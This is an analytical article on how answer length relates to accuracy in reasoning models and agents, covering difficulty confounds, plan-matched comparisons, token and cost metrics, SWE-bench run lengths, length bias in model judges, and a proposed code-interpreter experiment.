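On some tasks, longer reasoning goes with slightly better answers even within one model. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) divided each model's answers into four groups by length. Claude Opus 4.5's average score rose from 0.50 in the shortest group to 0.58 in the longest, and most other models' scores also rose modestly. The correlation was statistically significant for only two models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1, and was below 0.2 for both. A text can contain many causal links, so a model that keeps looking may find more of them. By contrast, a model that is still working on a contest problem after 20,000 tokens has often gone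 wrong.

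## Comparing long and short answers that follow the same plan

A model writes more on hard questions and also gets more of them wrong, so longer answers would be less accurate on average even if the extra text did no harm. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to remove this confound by comparing long and short answers in which a model followed the same plan for the same question. For most reasoning models, the longer answers were almost exactly as accurate as the shorter ones.

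### How hard questions make length look harmful

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It answers 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones correctly, regardless of the length of its answers. It writes long answers to 20 of the easy questions and 80 of the hard ones.

| Questions | Short answers that are right | Long answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
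| Hard | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All | 80 of 100 (80%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

The correlation between writing a long answer and being right is −0.31 over all 200 questions, but zero within each group. Someone who saw only the bottom row might ask the model to be brief, which would not change its accuracy in this example.

Real models show both parts of the confound. On the MATH-500 problem set, *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found that answers were longer on problems rated as harder, and that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones.

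But the relation doesn't vanish within groups as neatly as in the example. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, sampled 20 answers per question from four open-weights models on three mathematics contests. They sorted each model's questions into thirds by how often the model solved them. The table gives the average reasoning length, in thousands of tokens, of right answers and then wrong ones.

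| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 5.3 / 11.1 | 11.4 / 17.1 | 12.4 / 16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4.9 / 13.7 | 10.9 / 17.3 | 14.4 / 15.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 8.4 / none wrong | 14.8 / 21.6 | 19.1 / 22.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 13.0 / none wrong | 15.3 / 20.9 | 23.0 / 31.7 |

Right answers to hard questions were 1.8 to 2.9 times as long as right answers to easy ones, so difficulty affects length. But wrong answers were still longer than right ones in every difficulty group that had any, except the hardest third of a multiple-choice science test. There, right answers were as long as wrong ones or slightly longer, perhaps because some were lucky guesses.

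Questions within the same third still differ in difficulty, so Hassid and colleagues also compared each model's answers to the same question. Averaged over the contests, a model's shortest answer was right 14 to 35 percentage points more often than its longest.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, found that this pattern comes mostly from questions that a model solves between a quarter and three quarters of the time. On these questions, accuracy was highest at about the average length of a correct answer and lower for much shorter or much longer answers. Length made little difference on easier and harder questions, partly because accuracy close to 0% or 100% has little room to vary.

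Question difficulty therefore explains only part of the relation. Differences in approach between attempts at the same question may explain much of the rest.

### Matching the plan

Wang and Reid had 25 models answer the same questions repeatedly, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. They looked for pairs in which one answer had at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the other and both followed the same plan. They didn't edit the text, so both answers were ones the model would naturally write.

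A judge model, Qwen3-Next-80B, assessed whether the plans in each pair of answers matched, with the numbers hidden. For the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, a program first checked that both answers performed the same operations in the same structure. That check doesn't work on the more symbolic problems in MATH-500, so only the judge assessed those pairs.

The result for each model is the accuracy of its longer answers minus that of its shorter ones. Pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong add nothing to this difference. If only the longer answer is right in W of n pairs, and only the shorter one is right in L, the difference is (W − L)/n. With 1,000 pairs, W = 40 and L = 45, it is −0.005.

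Wang and Reid also had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the MATH-500 pairs that could change the result, plus a sample of the others. The table shows the differences on MATH-500 under each judge, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Models | First judge | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.005 (−0.010 to 0.000) | −0.007 (−0.012 to −0.001) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillations | +0.019 (+0.010 to +0.027) | +0.032 (+0.022 to +0.043) |
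| Non-reasoning models | +0.004 (−0.016 to +0.023) | −0.024 (−0.046 to −0.002) |

The "independently trained" models are reasoning models from developers other than DeepSeek, such as Qwen3, Magistral and gpt-oss. Their longer answers were correct less often by about half a percentage point, which is too little to matter in practice.

The distilled models, which were trained on R1's outputs, did slightly better when they wrote more. Other groups' models built from the same base and teacher did not, so Wang and Reid attribute the gain to a quirk of DeepSeek's released versions.

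Changing the judge changed the sign of the length effect for non-reasoning models, although Wang and Reid say it only sharpened the contrast. These models' longer answers were not detectably more or less accurate than their shorter ones under the first judge, but were 2.4 points less accurate under the second, with an interval that excludes zero.

On GSM8K, some non-reasoning models did better with longer answers. The difference was +0.079 for Mistral-7B and +0.046 for Qwen3-0.6B with its reasoning mode off. A model that has not learned to reason at length may skip steps in its short answers, so writing out more of the same plan could help. These results call for some caution because Opus did not check the GSM8K pairs, and its check of the MATH-500 pairs changed the figure for non-reasoning models.

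### How much did the plan explain?

The most striking contrast in the study is for Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode. Its length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252 before answers were matched by plan. Among answers with the same plan, the difference in accuracy between long and short ones was about zero. The two results are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly.

Matched answers share a question as well as a plan. Wang and Reid don't say whether the −0.252 comes from comparing answers to the same question, and they don't report results for same-question pairs with different plans. Hassid and colleagues found large gaps between answers to the same question, which suggests that the plan accounts for a good part of the change, but they compared the two most extreme answers out of 20 and used mostly different models.

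Matching answers by plan may also have reduced the differences. If a model goes wrong by taking an unusual step, the judge may decide that its plan no longer matches the correct answer's. That would remove many of the pairs with one right and one wrong answer, which are the only pairs the comparison uses. A near-zero difference is therefore good evidence about wordiness among answers that share a plan, but not about long answers in general.

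The raw relation between length and accuracy also varies by model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted answers to MATH-500 into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% among fairly short answers and fell to 44.4% in the longest group, while accuracy for QwQ and Qwen3 barely changed with length. The Qwen3 result is hard to reconcile with Wang and Reid's correlation, and with Althoubi's finding that length predicted Qwen3-8B's errors on the same problems. Different model sizes or length limits might explain the disagreement.

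### Elaboration and checking

Wang and Reid also used a labeling model to sort the extra text in the longer answers into ten types, including elaboration, restatement and two kinds of checking. The model had no information about which answers were right.

Suppose a model solving 3x + 5 = 20 writes that x = 6. A check, such as working out that 3 × 6 + 5 = 23, would expose the mistake, but an elaboration, such as adding that x is the unknown quantity in the question, would not.

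In pairs where only one answer was right, elaboration and restatement were about equally common whether that was the longer or the shorter answer. This held for every group of models and with either of two labeling models. Checking was more common when the longer answer was right. This was true of general verification in both the DeepSeek distillations and the independently trained models, and of putting a result back into the problem in the distillations. Two analyses of word frequencies, which did not need a labeling model, gave similar results.

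This association doesn't prove that the checks produced the right answers. In the independently trained models, longer answers won about as often as they lost, even though checks were more common in the wins. Perhaps the checks helped and other extra text did harm, or perhaps an attempt is easier to check when it is already going well.

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence that checks can repair mistakes. It maps the steps in 1,260 answers from five models and examines cases where a model corrected itself partway through. A grading model rated 64% of the original steps as correct, compared with 84% of the replacements. The replacements led to a correct final answer in 20% of cases, compared with 5% for the original steps.

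However, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, found that 85–95% of rechecks by four reasoning models on mathematics problems only confirmed an earlier result. They then built a system that looks up similar past checks whenever a model begins a new one, and tells the model to move on if those checks rarely found an error. This cut token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy.

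The system could safely skip many checks because their outcomes were predictable enough. Much of the checking was therefore padding, even though checking was the only kind of extra text that Wang and Reid linked to better answers. A check that finds nothing can still be useful, because the model can't be certain of the outcome beforehand.

### Rewriting the same reasoning

In a second experiment, Wang and Reid controlled the content more tightly. They took reasoning from four models on eight benchmarks and rewrote each piece in a concise and a wordy version with the same steps. The model then read the question and one version, with the numbers in the reasoning hidden, and had to complete the sentence "The answer is".

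The wordy versions typically raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points when a language model judged which rewrites were faithful, and by three to four times as much when an automatic check based on the arithmetic did. Such a modest effect is hard to measure if it depends that much on how the rewrites are filtered.

Wang and Reid report that 25 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark were positive under at least one method. This test is lenient because 20 of the combinations had two chances to pass. If every sign were an independent coin toss, about 21 of the 32 would pass. The results varied widely by task. Wordy reasoning raised OLMo-2-7B's accuracy by 27.6 points on a task about joining letters and lowered Qwen3-30B's by 20.6 points on one about coin flips.

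The masked numbers help explain why wordy text can be useful. In one of the paper's examples, a boy has 6 toys, buys 8, gives away 5 and doubles what is left. The concise version is a list of calculations, starting with 6 + 8 = 14, so masking the numbers leaves little except plus, minus and equals signs. The wordy version still describes the boy buying some toys, giving some away and doubling the rest, and the model can take the numbers from the question.

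The benefit of wordy text was larger under stricter masking, by a median factor of 3.24. This suggests that the benefit didn't come from giving the model more numbers to copy. The stricter test also used more random sampling, so the masking may not be the only reason for the increase. In ordinary use a model can see its own numbers, and Wang and Reid treat the result as a stress test.

They also tested whether extra tokens help regardless of content by padding concise solutions to GSM8K problems with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Across six models, the padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Solutions of similar length that explained the steps were 2 to 25 points more accurate than the padded ones.

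In another experiment, Wang and Reid cut a model's own reasoning from about 300 words to 27 while keeping the steps, and found no detectable loss of accuracy. This supports the padding reading less than it seems to, because the model had already done the reasoning when it wrote the 300 words. The test shows that the model could use a short summary of its reasoning, but not that it could have reached the same result in 27 words. All the rewriting experiments share this limit, because they measure the effect of reading wordy text rather than writing it.

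### The cases that matching removes

People who treat length as a warning sign mostly want to catch answers with a bad plan, but comparing only answers that share a plan leaves many of these out. In TopBench, Qwen3-Thinking filled its context window looking for a record that didn't exist. A short answer that estimated the insurance charge from similar people would have followed a different plan, so the two would not be paired, and the comparison would omit one of the clearest failures in the benchmark.

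Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of failure in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*. They collected 16 answers per question from each of ten reasoning models and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw each chain of thought as a graph, marking the attempts the model abandoned. Among answers to the same question, longer ones were less accurate for most models. A larger share of steps in abandoned attempts was more consistently associated with error, and this association was statistically significant for all ten models in both mathematics and science.

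They then tested whether abandoned attempts cause errors or only accompany them. They took chains of thought that had ended in a wrong answer, cut them off just after an abandoned attempt, and had the model continue with that attempt either kept or deleted. Deleting the last abandoned attempt raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 9.7% to 23.8% and gpt-oss-120b's from 16.5% to 27.3%. Deleting the first one instead raised each model's accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

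A bad start can apparently keep influencing a model after the model changes its approach. However, this evidence comes from editing only chains of thought that had failed, so it probably overrepresents harmful detours. In a successful answer, an abandoned attempt may have produced useful information.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues also found that answers with more reviewing were less accurate for most models. This result and Wang and Reid's finding about checks can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Feng, Kempe and colleagues count restating and deleting earlier work as reviewing, and a model with a bad plan has more to review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception in mathematics, where more reviewing went with higher accuracy.

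In programming, there is a similar contrast between checking a plan and changing it. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-0528's reasoning on code-generation tasks averaged 17,163 tokens when it failed and 7,102 when it succeeded. Successful reasoning mostly involved repeated checking, while unsuccessful reasoning more often involved repeated redesign.

### Wordy steps in code generation

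Wordiness can be associated with more success in one model and less in another. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, gave six reasoning models 100 Python tasks, 14 of which were hard. They asked the models to set out their reasoning in numbered steps, and measured wordiness as the average number of words per step.

The table shows the results on the hard tasks for the two models that differed most. Each pair of figures gives the average for solved tasks, then for unsolved ones.

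| Model | Words per step | Correlation with success | Number of steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 44.3 / 66.6 | −0.67 | 13.75 / 8.1 |
| QwQ | 42.4 / 29.7 | +0.71 | 4.5 / 6.2 |

Gemini did better with many short steps, and QwQ with a few detailed ones. Multiplying the average number of steps by the average words per step gives a rough total of about 610 words for Gemini on the tasks it solved and 540 on those it didn't, and about 190 and 185 for QwQ. The two strong and opposite correlations therefore mostly reflect how each model divided its reasoning into steps, and have little to do with how much it wrote.

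Each model solved only four of the 14 hard tasks. A correlation of 0.71 means that QwQ's steps were wordier on the solved task in about 38 of the 40 pairings of a solved task with an unsolved one. That would be unlikely by chance in a single test, but Xue and colleagues calculated many correlations, and a different result on one task would change this correlation considerably.

Task difficulty also confounds these correlations, because each one compares a single model's answers to different tasks, and even the hard tasks vary in difficulty. All six models attempted the same tasks, which makes the models easier to compare with each other but does not remove this confound.

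Xue and colleagues also changed the number of steps directly. Asking for 10% to 100% more steps on failed tasks sometimes produced a solution, but success did not rise steadily with the number of steps. Models often still solved the 86 standard tasks with 10–30% fewer steps, but on hard tasks most models began to fail after a cut of just 10%. Some of these failures may be ordinary variation between runs, because the baseline was tasks the models had already solved, not a second run with the same number of steps.

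In one example, cutting seven steps to four left out reading the input file and writing the output, and the program failed. Such steps are part of the plan, so removing them is very different from removing elaboration, but a count of words or tokens can't distinguish the two.

*Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) found that models with longer reasoning were not consistently more accurate at writing code or fixing bugs.

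### What is left of padding and compensation

The view that extra length is padding holds up well for elaboration and restatement. Among answers that follow the same plan, those with more of this text are neither better nor worse, at least when reasoning models solve contest mathematics. The view is wrong for text that carries out a necessary step and for the minority of checks that find a mistake. It also seems wrong for Mistral-7B on school arithmetic, where the longer version of the same plan was right more often.

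The compensation reading is harder to judge. If models wrote more because they couldn't calculate reliably, we might expect the longer answer in a matched pair to be wrong more often, and for most reasoning models it hardly ever was. But we would see the same result if the compensation worked, because a model might make a slip, become unsure, recheck the calculation and correct it, ending up as accurate as in a shorter attempt that went smoothly. The link between checks and right answers fits this account, and so do the repaired steps that Lee, Agarwal and colleagues observed.

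Researchers could separate these possibilities by finding where a matched pair diverges and recording whether the longer answer contained an error or a sign of doubt before the extra text began. They could also give the models a code interpreter and see whether the extra checks disappear. Wang and Reid tested models without tools, so their study can't show whether the text that disappears in tool mode is elaboration, checking or written calculation.

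Verbosity compensation could still explain why wordy answers to factual questions are often wrong, since those answers usually have no plan to match. For longer reasoning, the evidence points more to failed approaches than to wordy explanations. This weakens TopBench's inference from wordiness to poor reasoning, because its average lengths don't distinguish a model that explains each step at length from one that repeatedly starts over.

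## Using length to score agents

Agent benchmarks usually report accuracy and some measure of length, such as tokens, turns or cost. The length measures help people decide what to pay for, but they don't reliably show how well an agent reasons. One common way of combining length with accuracy can rank a weaker system above a stronger one.

### Formulas for length and cost

In the table, A is accuracy in percent and T is the average number of tokens per question. Subscript 1 marks the version of a system that uses fewer tokens, and subscript 2 marks the version that uses more.

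| Measure | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Tokens beside accuracy | A and T, given separately |
| Accuracy per thousand tokens | A ÷ (T ÷ 1,000) |
| Extra tokens per point gained | (T₂ − T₁) ÷ (A₂ − A₁) |
| Turns | Number of times the model writes and gets a result back |
| Cost per task | Input tokens × price + cached tokens × price + output tokens × price |

Artificial Analysis reports cost as well as tokens. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, which scored 57 points and used 54.3 million tokens, costs $6.24 per task. It writes less than the median for its price class, but its price of $50 per million output tokens is five times the median. According to its *Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis calculates the cost per task by weighting each benchmark's cost by that benchmark's share of the index.

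Models can rank in opposite orders by tokens used and by cost. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, a DeepLearning.AI article, compares three models from late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 used the fewest tokens on the index, 48 million, but cost $1,498 to test. GPT-5.1 used 81 million and cost $859.

Cost can also change when the model's behavior doesn't. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task at maximum effort. It would have cost about $5.16 if Anthropic had not cut the price of reading cached context from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens.

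*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) defines the length of a run as its number of iterations, or turns, and its cost as all the tokens the agent consumes. The current Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis allows up to 500 turns per task on simulated office projects and 50 on workflows that span several business apps. One turn can be a single short command or thousands of tokens of reasoning, so the number of turns is a poor substitute for the number of tokens.

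Until November 2026, Artificial Analysis recounted all output in its speed tests with one OpenAI tokenizer, so that differences in how companies split text didn't matter. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, it now uses the token counts that providers report, which include hidden reasoning and match what customers pay for.

### A ratio that prefers the weaker setting

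In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (September 2026), Zeng, Hua and colleagues compared Qwen-4B with and without reasoning before it answered, using the same weights and changing nothing else.

| Thinking | Accuracy | Tokens | Points per thousand tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On | 77.1% | 8,728 | 8.8 |
| Off | 53.0% | 1,943 | 27.3 |

Measured in percentage points of accuracy per thousand tokens, the model scores three times as high with thinking off, although it gets twice as many questions wrong. A model that answered "7" to every question in a single token and was right 1% of the time would score 1,000.

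The number of extra tokens per point is a more useful comparison. Thinking adds 6,785 tokens per question and 24.1 points, or about 281 tokens per question for each point. One point is one more right answer per hundred questions, so each additional right answer takes about 28,000 extra tokens. That may be worthwhile for an engineering calculation but not for a trivia app.

The ratio does answer one narrow question, which is how many tokens a right answer takes on average. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents' efficiency, describes "cost-of-pass" measures, which combine cost with the chance of success. The simplest version divides the cost of an attempt by its success rate. With tokens as the cost, that is 1,943 ÷ 0.530, or about 3,700 tokens per right answer with thinking off, and about 11,300 with thinking on. Each figure is the reciprocal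 of the ratio.

They would be the expected costs of a right answer if someone could recognize a wrong answer and try again, with the same chance of success each time. On a real benchmark, some questions are too hard for the model without thinking, so it may fail them on every attempt. Many users also can't tell when an answer is wrong.

The ratio of accuracy to length can rise even when a method makes a model much less accurate. Zeng and colleagues tested ways of shortening the reasoning of Qwen-0.6B, which scored 40.7% with 5,890 tokens. A method called NoThink cut the length to 1,156 tokens but lowered accuracy to 10.3%, and the ratio rose from 6.9 to 8.9 percentage points per thousand tokens.

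When two systems are about equally accurate, the ratio ranks them sensibly but isn't needed, because the token counts alone show the difference. For example, one of Zeng and colleagues' training methods reduced Qwen-4B's average on four mathematics benchmarks from 6,132 tokens to 2,026, while accuracy went from 62.4% to 62.3%.

### Accuracy plotted against cost

A chart of accuracy against cost avoids the ratio's problem because it doesn't assume an exchange rate between the two. One version of a system clearly beats another only if it is more accurate at no greater cost, or cheaper and at least as accurate. The versions that no other version beats form the Pareto frontier, and users can choose among them according to how serious a mistake would be.

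*CoT²-Meta* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a system that explores several lines of reasoning, scores them, drops the weak ones and repairs others. The table gives accuracy averaged over three benchmarks for the full system and three reduced versions.

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens | Points per thousand tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 86.3% | 5,280 | 16.4 |
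| One line of reasoning | 72.7% | 1,929 | 37.7 |
| No scoring of steps | 79.4% | 6,120 | 13.0 |
| No dropping of weak lines | 81.2% | 9,850 | 8.2 |

The full system beats the last two versions because it is more accurate and uses fewer tokens. The single line of reasoning is 13.6 points less accurate than the full system but uses far fewer tokens, so both belong on the frontier. Ranking by the ratio would put the single line far ahead without showing its lower accuracy.

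Ma, Gao and colleagues also count every model call toward the budget, including the calls that score and repair the reasoning. Without this rule, a system could look efficient by moving its work into uncounted calls.

A curve of score against tokens also shows diminishing returns. Artificial Analysis ran Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort settings on the then-current version of its index. The model scored 58 with 13.1 million tokens at the lowest setting and 66 with 143.7 million at the highest, an average of about 16 million more tokens for each point gained. The last step, from extra-high to maximum effort, raised the score from 65 to 66 and the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

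Comparing models at only one effort setting can mislead. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Fable 5 at lower cost near the top of the index. At lower effort settings, Opus 5 was slightly behind the GPT-5.6 models on the same chart.

Yang and colleagues recommend comparing agents either at equal cost or at about equal quality. Artificial Analysis (2026) made the second kind of comparison in September, reporting that GPT-6 Astra tied with Fable 5.1 on its Coding Agent Index at about 60% of the cost, mainly because Astra used fewer tokens than any other agent in the index. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* also charts the cost of reaching fixed levels of capability over time.

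### From cost to reasoning quality

All of these comparisons treat length as a use of resources, which a researcher can measure without knowing what the extra text was for. Judging reasoning by length requires that knowledge, and TopBench infers weak reasoning from wordy answers without it.

Zeng and colleagues define reasoning quality as the ability to reach higher accuracy with a low but reasonable number of tokens. This is a fair definition of efficient reasoning, but under it, if two models give equally sound arguments, the one that explains its argument more fully counts as the worse reasoner.

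Their own results show how a token limit can distort such a judgment. At a budget of about 2,000 tokens, a version of Qwen-8B trained to be brief scored 62.7% on mathematics and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.4%. But Kimi K2 Thinking averaged exactly 2,048 tokens on AIME problems and got none right, so the limit almost certainly cut off every answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 2,020 tokens on the same problems and scored 10%, so the limit probably cut off most of its answers too.

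The comparison is useful to someone limited to 2,000 tokens per question. It is very weak evidence that the small model reasons better, because the larger models had not been trained to finish within that limit.

### What tools add to the count

For a model that only writes text, cost is roughly proportional to the number of tokens it generates. For an agent, Yang and colleagues add the costs of running tools, storing and retrieving memory, and retrying after failures. They point out that a short plan can be inefficient if it leads to repeated failures, and that a longer plan may save money by preventing them.

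Tools also add input that a count of output tokens misses. Before a model can call a tool, it needs a description of what the tool does and what arguments it takes. Many agents get these descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside services. If tool i has a description of τᵢ tokens and the agent rereads all the descriptions on each of K turns, the overhead is

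K × (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ).

*Tool Attention Is All You Need* (Sadani and Kumar, 2026) cites audits that put this overhead at 15,000 to 55,000 tokens per turn for agents connected to four to six services. With 120 tools, an average description of 395 tokens and 30 turns, the overhead totals about 1.4 million tokens, none of which are included in the response length.

These audits come mostly from engineering blogs and company documentation, and describe large sets of tools. A code interpreter alone adds far less than these sets do. In its simulated office projects, for example, Artificial Analysis gives agents one tool for running code and a few small ones for viewing images and submitting work.

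The overhead also depends on the software around the model. Sadani and Kumar propose keeping a short summary of every tool in the context and loading full descriptions only for the relevant ones. In a simulation, this cut the tool text from 47,300 tokens per turn to 2,400. They did not test it with live agents, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. Still, two agents with the same model could differ greatly in total tokens without reasoning any differently.

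Agents also reread tool results and earlier turns. For Claude Fable 5.1, cutting the price of cached context by $0.75 per million tokens saved about $1.40 per task, so the model must have read about 1.9 million cached tokens per task on average.

*CoT²-Meta* also shows how misleading an average per turn can be. The full system made 15.2 model calls per question and used 5,280 tokens, or about 350 per call. The version with one line of reasoning used 1,929 tokens in a single call. The full system therefore used 82% fewer tokens per call but 2.7 times as many in total.

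### Are failed runs longer?

If failed runs were reliably longer than successful ones, developers could use length to spot runs that are likely to fail. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) tested three software agents on two sets of real programming issues and found that failed runs were longer on average in every case. The table shows the differences.

| Agent | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
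| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-agent | 12.6% | 18.5% |
| OpenHands | 31.0% | 82.5% |
| Prometheus | 56.6% | 50.7% |

The percentage increase in steps on failed runs depends partly on how many steps an agent usually takes. On SWE-bench Lite, both SWE-agent and OpenHands took about 20 more steps when they failed than when they succeeded. This is a smaller percentage increase for SWE-agent because its runs usually have two to three times as many steps as OpenHands runs.

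*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026), a much larger study, analyzed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's failed runs were again longer than its successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. But every agent also took more steps on harder issues, so difficulty could explain much of the gap.

Mehtiyev and Assunção then compared different agents on the same issue, using the 416 issues that some agents solved and others didn't. The result reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 63% of the issues.

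This comparison also has a confound, because successful runs come disproportionately from stronger agents. If strong agents tend to read more code and run more tests, their runs will be longer whether or not the extra steps helped on a particular issue. Running one agent on the same issue many times would give the best evidence, but the data contain only one run per agent per issue. The reversal is a good reason not to treat a long run as a sign of failure, but it doesn't show that more steps cause success.

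Even when only successful runs are counted, agents should be compared on the same tasks. *SWE-smith* (2025) reports that its open model SWE-agent-LM-32B averaged 24.9 steps on the issues it solved, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 29.1. On the issues that both solved, the averages were 24.8 and 25.6. Most of the apparent difference in efficiency came from Claude solving harder issues.

Limits on cost or steps also affect how long failed runs are. More than half of SWE-agent-LM-32B's failed runs ended because they reached one of these limits, often before the agent had changed any source code. Raising the limit would make many of those failures longer, even if the agent behaved as before. Some of these runs were probably stuck, since over a quarter of the model's runs contained a repetitive sequence of at least ten actions, compared with under 4% for Claude.

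Runs that stay short even when tasks get harder can also be a bad sign. In *SWE-EVO* (2025), which tests agents on larger software updates, stronger models took more turns on harder tasks, while weaker models adjusted much less.

The content of a run is more informative than its length. On one issue in the study by Mehtiyev and Assunção, Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps and GPT-4 took 36. Claude reproduced the bug, made one edit and tested it. GPT-4 found the right file but made edits with 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

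Across the 19 agents, those that read more code before their first edit tended to solve more issues (a correlation of 0.68), as did those that spent a larger share of their steps on testing (0.50). Newer models are better at many things, so these correlations don't show that reading or testing first causes success. One agent solved 78% of the issues with almost no testing.

Some reasoning failures would be hard to detect from any count of actions. In one issue, the plotting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution each time someone saved and reloaded it on certain screens. The correct fix was three lines in the function that saves the figure, but none of the 19 agents solved the issue. The best agent took 61 steps, found the right file and understood the doubling. It then edited four other files that control how figures appear on screen, so the library still saved the wrong value.

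An agent's solution can pass the tests even when its process was flawed. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) describes an earlier system, AgentLens, that scores the steps of a run separately from its outcome and can expose such solutions.

### Judges that prefer long answers

Separate scores for reasoning often come from another language model, and that judge may itself respond to length. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures this with pairs of answers in which one is correct:

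length bias = accuracy when the correct answer is longer − accuracy when it is shorter.

If a judge picks the correct answer 85% of the time when that answer is longer and 60% of the time when it is shorter, the judge's length bias is 25 percentage points. The measure is imperfect because a fuller correct answer may also be easier to recognize as correct.

*Judging the Judges* avoids this problem by deliberately changing the length of answers. When one answer in a pair contained added filler, three of the five judges favored the longer answer, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44. GPT-4o scored −0.04, and Claude, which favored shorter answers, scored −0.12. When the researchers had cut the shorter answer off, all five judges usually chose the longer one, with accuracies of 0.88 to 1.00. GPT-4o and Claude could therefore distinguish useful length from filler fairly well.

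A judge biased toward long answers could give a text-only answer a higher reasoning score than a tool-mode answer just because the text-only answer contains more prose.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests either telling the judge to penalize unnecessary length or cutting all answers to the same length before judging. Cutting answers seems risky for mathematics, where the decisive step may come at the end. Artificial Analysis instead adjusts scores for length on HealthBench, a test of replies to health questions.

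For its office projects, Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judges from different companies, with one judge deciding each comparison. This reduces favoritism toward a judge's own model family, but it wouldn't remove a preference for length that all three judges share.

*One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of the reward models that score answers during training, cites earlier work finding that attempts to remove length bias often overcorrect and make the trained model worse. The paper tests for the bias with three answers to each mathematics question: a short correct one, a wrong one, and a correct one expanded to an average of 477 words. The goal is to ensure that wordiness alone never puts a wrong answer ahead of a correct one, not to make the model ignore length altogether.

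### A fair test of the code interpreter

None of the experiments covered so far has all the controls needed to show why a code interpreter changes answer length. A better test would give one model the same questions in four conditions.

| Condition | What a comparison with plain text-only mode would show |
| --- | --- |
| Text-only mode | – |
| Text-only mode with a request to be brief | How much text the model can drop without losing accuracy |
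| A code tool that returns nothing useful | The effect of the tool's description, format and calling procedure |
| A working code interpreter | The full effect of tool access |

The difference between the last two conditions would show what the program's results contribute. The control tool could accept code and confirm that it ran, but return no output. The prompt must let the model calculate in words at any point. Otherwise the control would mostly measure how badly a model does when it has to rely on a broken tool, which was a problem in the school-arithmetic experiment.

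Tool use should be optional in the working condition too, and the researchers should report how often the model ran code. The model needs the same information in all four conditions, so if the questions involve a table, every prompt should contain the same rows. Effort settings and limits on total generated tokens should also match, and the researchers should report how many answers hit a limit.

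For every answer, the researchers should report these tokens separately:

- hidden reasoning, or a total that includes it if the provider doesn't separate it
- visible prose
- code
- tool descriptions
- tool results
- context that the model reads again, with the cached part listed separately

These counts would let readers calculate response length, total tokens and cost for themselves. Medians should accompany the averages.

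The questions should vary in both difficulty and amount of calculation. They should include some long calculations that the model nearly always gets right in words, because these help separate offloading from compensation.

Researchers should measure difficulty in a separate set of text-only runs. If they used the runs being compared, the "hard" group would include questions that the model got wrong by bad luck. The model would get some of those right on a second attempt even without the interpreter, so the interpreter would seem to help more than it does.

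Splitting answers by correctness also needs care, because right answers in tool mode may include answers to harder questions that the model can't solve without the tool, and these would raise the average length. The cleanest length comparison uses only questions that the model solves in both modes, as *SWE-smith* did for two models. The researchers should report questions solved in only one mode, or in neither, as separate groups.

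Human graders or a tested judge model should then score the reasoning without being told which condition each answer came from, though any code in the answer may reveal it. The researchers could test a judge model for length bias beforehand by giving it short and padded versions of the same solutions. The score should cover whether the method fits the question, whether each step follows and whether the answer justifies its conclusion. Arithmetic mistakes should have a separate score.

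The test would also need more questions than many existing tests have. Suppose the interpreter changes whether the answer is right on a fifth of the questions, about as often as tools did for DeepEyesV2. With 500 questions and one run in each mode, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.2 ÷ 500), or 2 percentage points, so a gain of 3 points could easily be chance. With 2,000 questions, the standard error falls to 1 point. Running each question several times in each mode would reduce the error further and show how often answers change by chance.
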